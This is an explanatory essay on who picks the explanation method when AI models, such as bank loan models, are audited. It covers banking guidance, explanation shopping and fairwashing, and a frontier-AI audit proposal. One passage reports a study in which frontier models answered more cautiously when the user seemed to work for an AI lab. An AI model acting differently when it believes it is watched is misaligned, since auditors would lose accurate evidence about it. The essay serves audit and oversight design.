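# Who chooses the explanation method when a developer's AI model is audited

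## How one model can have several explanations, and where the choice is made

In an audit of an AI model, an outside party examines how the model behaves and whether its developer's claims about it are true. Some audits rely on explanations of the model's decisions. For example, if a bank's model refuses loans, the bank may show an auditor which facts about an applicant counted most, and the auditor may use this to judge whether the model relies on something it should not, such as the applicant's sex. Most modern models are too complex for anyone to read these reasons directly, so the explanation has to come from a separate procedure, called an explanation method. There are many such methods. Two methods, or one method with two settings, can give different explanations of the same decision, so the audit's findings depend partly on who chose the method.

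### The parties, the methods and the access they need

The developer is the organisation that built the model. The auditor is an outside person or body that checks the model or the developer's claims about it. A third group never sees the model and has to rely on the auditor's conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers in this group. For a lending model, the group would include the bank's regulator and rejected applicants.

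Some models, such as small decision trees, need no explanation method because anyone can follow them from input to output. For the rest, developers and auditors use post-hoc explanations, which they compute after the fact for models not designed to be readable. An individual explanation covers one output, such as a refusal, and a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour.

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP. SHAP starts from the model's average output over some set of cases, then adds the applicant's details one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the size of a change can depend on which details were added before it, SHAP averages over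 every possible order. The resulting contributions, called Shapley values in game theory, add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average. The other common example, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the case, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as the contributions.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that it would have approved her with a balance of $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that turning 34 while she saves the money won't matter. With a complex model, neither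 assumption has to be true, even though the explanation is correct.

Another method is to train a small, readable stand-in model to copy the large model's outputs, and then read the stand-in instead. Often many stand-ins copy the original about equally well but differ in how fair they look.

For neural networks there are also interpretability tools, which read the network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether that activity contains a given piece of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activity down into many parts, which researchers then try to label.

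Which of these an auditor can use depends on their access to the system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the internal activity and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two, and outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access slightly differently, including the source code and training procedure, and argues that black-box access is the least an auditor should have.

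An auditor with black-box access can run a behavioural test, which checks what a model does with chosen inputs but not why. The auditor can also use LIME, stand-in models, a search for counterfactuals, and, given a suitable set of cases for comparison, SHAP. Interpretability tools need access to the model's internals, so a developer that grants only black-box access rules them out, even if it never discusses methods.

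### One refusal with two main reasons

Two correct explanations of the same credit decision can differ. For example, a bank's scorecard might add up points for income, credit history and card use, and require 80 points to pass. If an applicant scores 65, the bank has to say what mainly accounts for the refusal. It does this by comparing her with a reference group, the set of cases against which an attribution measures hers. Two obvious groups are the applicants who just passed and all applicants, and a US credit rule reproduced by the Federal Reserve allows either.

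| | Income | Credit history | Card use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 30 | 15 | 65 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 33 | 22 | 80 |
| Her gap | 5 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 34 | 18 | 84 |
| Her gap | 12 | 4 | 3 | 19 |

Her largest gap is in card use when she is compared with the applicants who just passed. When she is compared with all applicants, her largest gap is in income and her smallest is in card use.

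These gaps are, apart from their sign, the SHAP values for the two reference groups. The scorecard is additive, meaning that the score is a plain sum of points, with no input changing what another is worth. Write p(i) for the applicant's points on input i and m(i) for the reference group's average points on it. SHAP needs a score for the situation in which only some of her inputs are known. It takes her own values for the known inputs, fills in the unknown ones from members of the reference group, and averages. On this card the result is the sum of p over the known inputs plus the sum of m over the unknown ones. When one more input i becomes known, m(i) drops out of the sum and p(i) replaces it, so the score moves by

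p(i) − m(i)

whichever inputs were known before. The step is the same size in every order, and so is its average, which is the SHAP value. For income and the applicants who just passed, it is 20 − 25 = −5. The three values for that group are −5, −3 and −7, which add up to 65 − 80 = −15. For all applicants they are −12, −4 and −3, which add up to 65 − 84 = −19. The minus signs only record that each input pulls her score below the group's.

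Lundberg and Lee gave this result for linear models, assuming that the inputs are statistically independent. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved it for additive models in general, however the inputs depend on each other, provided that SHAP fills in the unknown inputs as described here.

Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. One tells us how she differs from people who only just got through, and the other how she differs from applicants in general. More access to the model would not decide between them, since everything about this scorecard is already known. Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that attributions of this kind always explain a case in contrast to reference cases, and that methods sharing the same mathematics disagree because they use different reference cases.

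*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), from the model risk department of the bank Wells Fargo, calls a refusal straightforward to explain for additive models, such as scorecards, and harder to explain once inputs interact. In more complex models too, the main reason for a refusal can change with the comparison group. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and scored them with a model made of many decision trees. One applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of her available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her late payment was the largest factor. Her use of revolving credit became the largest factor when she was compared with narrow passers whose payment histories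 were closer to her own and who used 27 percent of their credit on average. An instruction to compare her with applicants who narrowly passed would therefore allow either answer.

### Where someone chooses

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) distinguishes three ways to change an explanation without changing the model or its data: changing the method, changing its settings, or using the randomness in some methods. In an audit, someone also chooses which cases to explain and what to report.

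Even people with no motive to favor a particular explanation method may choose different ones for the same model. In *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025) gave 124 participants in a graduate course the same trained model, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and asked them to explain it to its users. Their solutions included SHAP, LIME and at least three other techniques. Such methods often give conflicting explanations of the same case, and according to Goethals and colleagues, a complex model's decision generally has no "true internal reason" that could show which explanation is right.

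Settings include the reference group and choices that seem routine. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that sorting ages into bands before running SHAP can lower the apparent importance of age, even though the model is unchanged. Some users compare a case with an input of all zeros, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that this can give odd results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Others compare the case with a group's average member instead of each member in turn. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) treats these two approaches as equivalent only for linear models.

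How SHAP fills in unknown inputs is also a setting, and it can change the explanation. Merrick and Taly imagine a hiring rule that accepts every man and no woman, in a population where all the good lifters are men. They use SHAP to explain why it accepts a man who lifts well. If SHAP fills in the unknown inputs from applicants in general, it attributes 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting. If it draws only on applicants who match him on the known inputs, it attributes 0.05 to each, and an auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a rule that seems to depend as much on lifting as on sex.

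Individual explanations cover one decision each, so someone has to choose which decisions to explain. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a provider who claims to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes but avoids any that mention sex, relationship or marital status. When they tested this on a standard income dataset, eight of the first hundred explanations were inconsistent with the provider's claim. An auditor who looked at only the first ten would have had no grounds for complaint, because all ten were consistent with it.

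Someone also has to choose which run to keep, because many methods draw random samples and can give different results for the same case. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists three sources of randomness: the combinations of inputs that SHAP tries, the background cases that supply values for the inputs left out, and the training of the model. Goethals and colleagues point out that a provider can repeat the procedure until it returns an explanation the provider likes.

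The last choice is what to put in the report, including the stated reason for selecting an explanation. Hinns and colleagues discuss a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 who is refused a loan, and they list five correct counterfactuals. If the best counterfactual is the one that changes the fewest facts, the explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had been a man earning €3,000 more. If it is the one with the smallest overall distance from her actual data, on a common way of scaling the inputs, the explanation is that she would have got it if she had been a year older, with a permanent job and €1,000 more in income. Both rules are reasonable, so a lender that looks at all five counterfactuals before announcing that it selects by distance can keep her sex out of the report and still appear to have followed a rule.

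### Shopping and falsification

Explanation shopping means trying or considering several explanation methods, or several versions of one, and presenting the most favourable explanation. Each explanation is a correct result of a recognised procedure, and Goethals and colleagues describe those that providers select in this way as technically correct. The bank with the scorecard would be shopping if it compared the applicant with those who narrowly passed in order to avoid discussing income, even though what it told her about card use would still be true.

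Falsification, unlike shopping for an explanation, involves inventing explanations, altering figures, or tampering with a model or its data so that explanations of the model look harmless. Researchers have shown that such tampering is possible. Shopping can mislead just as badly. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model is fair, and observes that a dishonest party can do this by picking a suitable stand-in model from a set of plausible ones.

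Auditors need different checks for invented figures and for shopping. Rerunning the method exposes an invented figure but not shopping, because the chosen explanation comes out the same as before. Hinns and colleagues stress that an auditor cannot tell from a successful rerun which alternatives the provider looked at and withheld. They use "cherry-picking" only for a provider who reports an explanation that ranks below another by a rule fixed in advance. Shopping is broader because it includes choosing the rule.

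Goethals and colleagues consider only deliberate selection, but a developer can also choose a method by its result without bad faith, for example by trying four and keeping the one that "makes sense". The harm depends on whose interests are at stake. A team debugging its own model benefits from seeing several explanations. When the provider and the recipient want different things, as when a refused applicant suspects discrimination, the provider has a reason to prefer some explanations over others. An audit is usually closer to the second situation, since the developer stands to lose from a bad finding.

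People give five main answers to who should choose the explanation method. Some would leave the choice to the developer, which knows the model and its uses best. Others would give it to the auditor, who has less to gain from a flattering result. A third group wants a public rule-maker, such as a regulator or a standards body, to prescribe the method for everyone. A fourth cares more about when the choice is made than who makes it. They want the method, settings, cases and pass mark recorded before anyone sees a result, a practice scientists call pre-registration. The fifth group thinks nobody should choose, because they don't think explanations should count as audit evidence at all.

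## The case for the developer's choice, as banks practise it

Supporters of letting developers choose the explanation method can accept that developers prefer a good result to a bad one, as long as somebody with the knowledge and the power to object checks the choice. Banks have gone furthest in making such checks routine. They do this as part of model risk management, which covers how a bank builds, checks, approves and monitors the quantitative models it uses to grant loans, value assets or detect fraud.

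### Why the builder might choose best

The developer knows what the model is for and what its inputs mean. A bank's own modellers will know, for example, whether a zero under "months since last late payment" means the customer missed a payment this month or has never missed one. An outsider who did not know this could easily pick a reference group that made the attribution meaningless. US bank regulators accepted the general point in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, whose text the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces. They wrote that some checking "may be most effectively done by model developers and users", and that outside contractors need extra time to understand a bank's data and systems.

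No explanation method suits every model or every question. A refused applicant may want to know what would have to change for her to be approved, which she can learn from a counterfactual, while a manager deciding whether to use the model for a new kind of borrower needs a global explanation. The regulators made the same point about statistical tests in 2011, when they wrote that each test has strengths and weaknesses and that a bank should use several.

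Prescribed explanation methods also become outdated. SR 11-7 came out five years before LIME and six years before SHAP, so regulators could not have prescribed either in 2011. Because they prescribed no method, banks could adopt both without waiting for new guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) told the White House's science and technology office that the guidance had gone nearly 15 years without a meaningful update and was still an effective foundation, even for banks adopting AI. CBA represents lenders, who have an interest in flexible guidance, but few rules that named a technique in 2011 would have lasted as well. Stanley (2026) points out a limit to this argument in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. Regulators may find AI too fast-moving for definitive guidance, but banks still have to face its risks.

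Banks also have reasons to keep their models confidential. A lending model is a trade secret, its training data contain customers' financial histories, and a detailed account of how a fraud model works would help fraudsters. A validator, someone in the bank who checks a model they did not build, can have full white-box access without any of this information leaving the bank. An outside auditor often has less access, so the validator may have more explanation methods to choose from.

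These are good reasons for the developer to propose a method, but weaker reasons for accepting its proposal unchecked, because the knowledge that helps a team find a suitable method also helps it guess which method will look good. The regulators saw a similar problem in 2011 with the business managers who use a bank's models. They wrote that such managers are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them", and their remedy was to have someone else challenge the outcomes.

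### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many other banks, adopted it in 2017. The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge: critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". A critique that nobody acts on therefore does not meet the standard.

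According to the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives the more independent they are of the team that built the model, and they should have no stake in whether it passes. A bank can strengthen these incentives by tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations, and by having a culture that welcomes questions.

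Competence includes technical skill and familiarity with the line of business that uses the model. For explanation methods, it would mean knowing, for example, that a SHAP value depends on how SHAP fills in the unknown inputs.

Validators' influence comes from explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, a manager with enough standing to get problems fixed, and the support of senior management. The regulators also suggested testing for this influence by looking for actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of the validators' findings.

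The regulators saw separation as a means to these goals. They wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and wanted banks to judge it by actions and outcomes.

### How a method passes through a bank

SR 11-7 has no rules specifically for explanation methods, but its general advice on modelling choices applies to them. Suppose a bank builds a model from many decision trees to approve personal loans, and its developers plan to explain refusals with SHAP by comparing each refused applicant with people who narrowly passed.

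The developers start with a clear statement of purpose, then document the design, data, assumptions and tests. The 2011 guidance treats comparison with alternative approaches as a fundamental part of sound modelling. For the loan model, the file should therefore explain why the developers chose SHAP and that reference group, and what happened when they tried others. A complete file would also be the best protection against explanation shopping, since it would contain the results the developers set aside. But the developers write the file themselves. The regulators knew that people who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, so they asked banks to give developers incentives to document their models.

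Validators normally review the file before the bank first uses the model. The guidance divides their work into three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, they examine the evidence for the developers' choices and run further tests where necessary. In ongoing monitoring, they check that the model still works as intended when customers or markets change. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's forecasts with what happened.

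If a validator reran SHAP on the loan model with all applicants as the reference group and the main reasons for refusal changed, that would not show that the developers had made a mistake. The 2011 guidance has a sensible rule for the equivalent situation in forecasting. A model's disagreement with a benchmark model is a reason to investigate, but the benchmark is only another prediction, perhaps from different data or methods, and may not be the better one.

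Outcomes analysis, a bank's most objective check on a model, helps much less with testing explanations. The bank will eventually learn which borrowers repaid and can use this to check the model's scores, but no later event will show whether income or card use was the main reason for a refusal.

The bank's board sets the overall framework and delegates most of the work to senior managers, who have to make sure that effective challenge takes place. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, it should reject the model. Internal auditors then assess the validators' work, including whether validators have "the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies". An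 auditor who has done some of the validation should not also assess the framework as a whole. After approval, the bank reviews the model at least once a year and validates any material change.

Finally, examiners from the Federal Reserve, the OCC or the FDIC may inspect the bank and read its documentation. They are the only people in this sequence who are not the bank's own staff or contractors.

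### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a much shorter text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC announced in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Banks had complained that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

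| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing and influence to effect change |
| Independence of validators | Separation from developers, suitable pay, explicit authority to challenge | Rigour of the review matters, not organisational structure |
| Conceptual soundness | Evidence for design choices, comparison with alternatives | Evidence for design choices; for some models, "interpretability measures" or benchmarking in place of theory |
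| Outcomes analysis | Detailed advice, including a range of tests and back-testing | Kept in brief; the approach depends on the model and the data |
| Vendor models | Vendor should supply evidence on design, testing and limits | Same principles apply, though the vendor may withhold code, data or methodology |
| Size of bank | FDIC version generally excluded banks under $1 billion | Most relevant above $30 billion |
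| Failure to comply | No general statement | No supervisory criticism |

Orrick regards the new line on independence as a notable shift. The principle has changed less than the detail, since the 2011 text already told banks to judge independence by results. The new text drops most of the passages a validator could cite in an argument with management, such as those on pay, on explicit authority to challenge developers and on the standing of the validators' own boss. The agencies still name misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict of interest that banks should deal with.

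The agencies now write that evaluating a model's theory may matter for judging the conceptual soundness of some models, while "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical for others. They do not define these measures or recommend any. The passage makes the choice of explanation method more important than it was in 2011. If a validator cannot judge a large tree-based model from its theory and turns to an explanation instead, a flattering explanation could help the model pass validation as well as improve the wording of a refusal letter.

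The bank also has more say over how much a model is checked. The agencies tie the amount of oversight to a model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its importance to business decisions. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it and monitor its performance. A bank with an urgent business need may also use a model before validation is complete, provided that it watches the model's limitations more closely, informs the people concerned and considers suitable controls.

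Smaller banks with many or complex models may still find the guidance relevant, so the threshold of $30 billion in total assets is not strict. Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, while Management Solutions' *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a consultancy's comparison, reports none in SR 11-7. The accounts differ because a footnote in the FDIC's version exempted most FDIC-supervised banks below $1 billion.

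The largest change limits what examiners can criticise. The agencies describe the new guidance as neither enforceable nor prescriptive, and state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. To criticise a bank for never trying a second reference group, an examiner would therefore have to show that the omission broke a law or made the bank unsafe. Lighter supervision in general has met political resistance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

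### Generative AI falls outside it

The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave their governance to each bank's general risk management. A language model that drafts credit assessments would therefore fall outside the guidance. The guidance still covers other AI models, which would include the tree-based loan model.

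The OCC announced in April that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy briefing dated 9 July, still described the request as planned. Five agencies had asked financial institutions about AI in 2021, including how they governed and controlled it. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 12 June that examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

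On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI systems in general, not only machines that outperform people. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since Bulletin 2026-13 covers the rest. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a system's risk. Banks may also adapt how independent their checks are, for example when they depend on a vendor's model that changes continuously. The framework sets no expectations for banks, so for the models closest to frontier AI, US banking offers principles to borrow but no tested procedure for choosing an explanation method.

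### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

Consumer credit law deals with explanations more directly. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary lets the lender choose the method of selecting those reasons. It describes two acceptable methods for a credit scoring system, both of which find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. That average can be taken over all applicants or over those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either method.

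These rules let the developer choose the method within loose limits. On the scorecard with the two reference groups, one approved method gives card use as the main reason and the other gives income. A third method need only produce results similar to those of one of them. The commentary forbids a lender to leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but which factors are principal depends on the method. It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A lender whose scorecard has three inputs could list them all, but when a model uses hundreds, the ranking determines which reasons the applicant learns.

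The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of the regulation, has been stricter about whether the reasons are true. In a 2022 circular, it stated that a lender cannot use the complexity or opacity of its technology as an excuse. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders have to be able to validate the approximation. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason on a standard checklist when it is not the actual one. RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance documents, treated the second circular as still in force in April 2026. The circulars rule out inaccurate explanations, but both of the scorecard's explanations are accurate, so neither circular settles which reference group to use.

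### Britain, the euro area and the Bank for International Settlements

Other supervisors also leave the choice of explanation method largely to banks, although CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority made independent validation one of the five principles in its statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Banks within its scope must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The authority also suggests that banks consider a model's explainability when they judge how complex it is, and so how much scrutiny it needs.

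Euro-area banks need their supervisor's permission to calculate capital requirements with an internal model. The European Central Bank's guide to these models, revised in July 2025, has a section on machine learning. The central bank wants such models to be adequately explainable, and complex only where their performance justifies it. Because the supervisor can refuse permission, a bank has to persuade the supervisor that its explanations are good enough. The guide covers capital, so it doesn't address the reasons a bank gives an applicant it turns down.

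*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, is more sceptical about the methods. Common techniques such as SHAP and LIME have known weaknesses, including inaccuracy and instability. The paper suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has safeguards to manage the extra risk. The bank would still be free to choose its model, but supervisors would rely less on the explanation it chose.

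### What a validator can do about the developer's choice

A validator with access to the model and the data can run a second explanation method. The 2011 guidance calls for validators to do their own analysis where necessary, and the 2026 guidance still calls for critical analysis of the developers' evidence. Neither gives validators the power to make developers adopt a different method. The 2011 guidance gave validators authority to challenge and escalate, and gave control staff authority to restrict the model's use. A validator could therefore hold up approval until the developers replaced an unsuitable method, but the developers would normally propose the replacement. The 2026 guidance refers to people with the standing to effect change but does not assign these powers to particular roles, so a validator's authority depends on the bank's own policy.

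This kind of power works well against a plainly wrong method but badly against explanation shopping, because the validator would find no error to report. The validator could object only if they knew why the developers chose the method, or if the bank had a policy that fixed the reference group for every case.

The validator also works for the bank. The bank can hire an outside firm instead, but under the 2011 guidance it agrees the scope in writing, and someone on its staff has to evaluate the results. How much this matters depends on who would suffer from a bad explanation. The regulators argued in 2011 that the bank as a whole bears model risk, and for many errors this is true. If a model underestimates defaults, the bank loses money, so it has good reason to pay someone to find the fault. But if an explanation conceals that a model relies on a stand-in for sex, the applicants it refuses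 are harmed first. The bank suffers only if someone finds out and it has to pay fines or compensation, or loses customers.

The 2026 definition of model risk sharpens this difference because it covers "adverse financial consequences" but omits damage to the bank's reputation, which the 2011 definition included. Discrimination can still count as model risk because lawsuits cost money, but a misleading explanation that nobody discovers may cost the bank nothing. Neither text requires the bank to show applicants or the public the explanations it set aside. The regulators also give no figures on how often validators get a model changed. The argument for the system therefore rests on its design, with little evidence of how well validators resist a developer who favours one explanation.

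The system is even harder to apply when a bank buys a model, because the developer is then an outside vendor. In 2011 the regulators told banks to require evidence from vendors about a model's design, intended use, test results and limitations. If the vendor withheld the code, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs and records how the output changes, and on comparison with other models. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model. It still advises the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The guidance addresses banks and gives them no way to make a vendor cooperate, although a bank can refuse to buy the model.

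A bank that can query the vendor's model freely can still run any explanation method that needs only black-box access. If the contract gives the bank only a score and a list of reasons for each applicant, the vendor has in effect chosen the explanation method. The bank's validators can compare the reasons with the scores of many applicants, but may not be able to tell which reference group produced them. The vendor may well know the model best, as the case for the developer's choice assumes, but the bank's validators have no authority over the vendor's staff. The bank remains responsible for the reasons in its refusal letters, even when it did not choose the method that produced them and cannot inspect it.

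## The case for the auditor's choice

A bank's validators can object to an explanation method but can rarely replace it. Supporters of the auditor's choice would let an outside auditor pick the method, because an audit tests a claim and they think the party making the claim should not pick the test. If a bank claims that its loan model ignores applicants' sex, for example, the auditor would decide whether to test the claim with SHAP, counterfactuals or another method, and which reference group to use.

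### Why the claimant should not pick the test

Passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if a false claim would probably have failed. Suppose a loan model does rely on sex, and each of four explanation methods has a 30 percent chance of missing this. An auditor who picks one method before seeing any results has a 30 percent chance of getting a clean picture. A developer who can try all four needs only one of them to miss the problem. If the methods miss it independently of one another, the chance of that is

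1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

The developer could therefore present a clean explanation of a discriminatory model about three times in four. These figures are invented, and real methods would often miss the same things, which would narrow the gap. But as long as the methods sometimes disagree, a clean result is weaker evidence when the developer chose the method after seeing the results. The same is true when an auditor tries all four methods and keeps a favourite.

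Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors made the fullest statement of the case in a January 2026 proposal. They give two reasons for distrusting a developer's own tests. The first is that developers cannot foresee every risk of their systems, and a close team may keep its doubts to itself. The second is that developers want to release models quickly, which puts safety staff under pressure to narrow their checks or approve a model early. Brundage and four of his co-authors work at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Others work at organisations that already test models or products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so some of the authors' employers could gain from a larger role for auditors.

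Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors "must have freedom in deciding their methods", which includes defining the metrics, deciding how to elicit the behaviour they are looking for, and setting the criteria for success or failure. Auditors should not be limited to validating approaches that the company selected. In support, the proposal cites AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations of frontier models. It makes this freedom conditional on auditors following established best practice, applying criteria fixed beforehand, and telling an oversight body which methods they used.

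The paper's principle covers methods of every kind, and most of its examples are behavioural tests, document reviews and interviews. Applying it to explanation methods is a natural extension of the paper, because the choice of reference group can determine what an audit finds, just as the choice of metric can.

Most of the proposal is about access, scope and independence, which affect the choice of method only indirectly. The argument about access goes back to the 2024 paper on black-box access by Casper and colleagues, whose lead author also co-wrote the 2026 proposal. They argued that white-box access lets auditors attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further to see what it can do. Documents and training data help auditors aim their tests. This argument concerns which methods are possible, not who should choose among them.

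Independence also matters indirectly, because a developer that can choose its auditor can look for one whose usual method suits it. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and to find ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the companies they check.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how confident the auditor is and which assumptions nobody has tested. Brundage and colleagues describe the auditor's freedom to choose methods only for audits in general, so the last column of the table shows what an auditor could do with that freedom at each level.

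| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration | Confidence | Methods within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | The auditor's own private tests and limited attempts to break the safeguards |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; safety documents; staff from several departments | At least several months | Carelessness and cherry-picked results come to light; sophisticated fraud may not | Repeating some of the company's tests, designing others, some use of model internals |
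| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; major decisions as they happen | Several years | Conclusions very likely true, barring sophisticated deception | Any area of concern, including extensive interpretability research |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything above, plus hardware, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Conclusions hold even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat | Checks by several separately selected teams, including attacks on the monitoring tools |

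The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. With enough investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain.

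Because AAL-1 rules out interpretability tools, the shortest audits are also the ones in which freedom of method means least.

AAL-2 is the first level at which the authors expect an auditor to detect cherry-picking. An auditor cannot detect it by rerunning the company's published test, but logs could show which other methods the company ran. But at AAL-2 the auditor sees only samples of the logs and has to assume they are representative.

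### Four powers that people run together

People who call for independent audits may want the auditor to choose the questions, choose the method, run it, or publish the result. An auditor can have any of these powers without the others.

Suppose a bank hires an auditor to check whether its loan model discriminates against women. The contract lets her choose the explanation method, and she chooses SHAP with all applicants as the reference group. But the bank limits the audit to personal loans, although it also uses the model for mortgages. Its analysts run SHAP on the bank's computers and send her the results for 200 refusals. She finds that a history of part-time work, which is more common among women, counts heavily against applicants. The bank then publishes a summary of her report that omits this finding as commercially sensitive.

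The auditor could choose any method, but she cannot say anything about mortgages. She does not know how the analysts picked the 200 refusals, or whether they ran SHAP more than once. The refused applicants have the most reason to care about part-time work, but they never hear about it.

A second auditor might have the right to publish his whole report but have to compare refused applicants with the bank's preferred reference group, people who narrowly passed. If many of those people had also worked part-time, part-time work would seem to matter little, and the bank would have no reason to fear the report's publication.

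Brundage and colleagues would give auditors much of the first three powers. A contract would set the scope, but auditors could adjust it when they found something new. They would have enough computing power to run their own tests, in secure environments where the company could not watch or influence them.

Who runs the test can matter even when the auditor and the developer have agreed on the method. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that a behavioural test run by the developer's staff may not give the same result as one run by an outsider.

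The proposal is weakest on publication. The board and senior executives would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary, which the company could publish itself if the auditor attested that it was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. In the invented case, the auditor could have refused to attest to a summary that omitted the finding on part-time work, but she could not have published the finding on her own.

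Auditors would also have some leverage over a company that refused access without a good reason. They should draw an adverse inference, meaning they should count the refusal against the company. Financial auditing standards contain similar rules. A developer could still block an explanation method by withholding what the method needs, but it would risk a worse report.

### The White House accord

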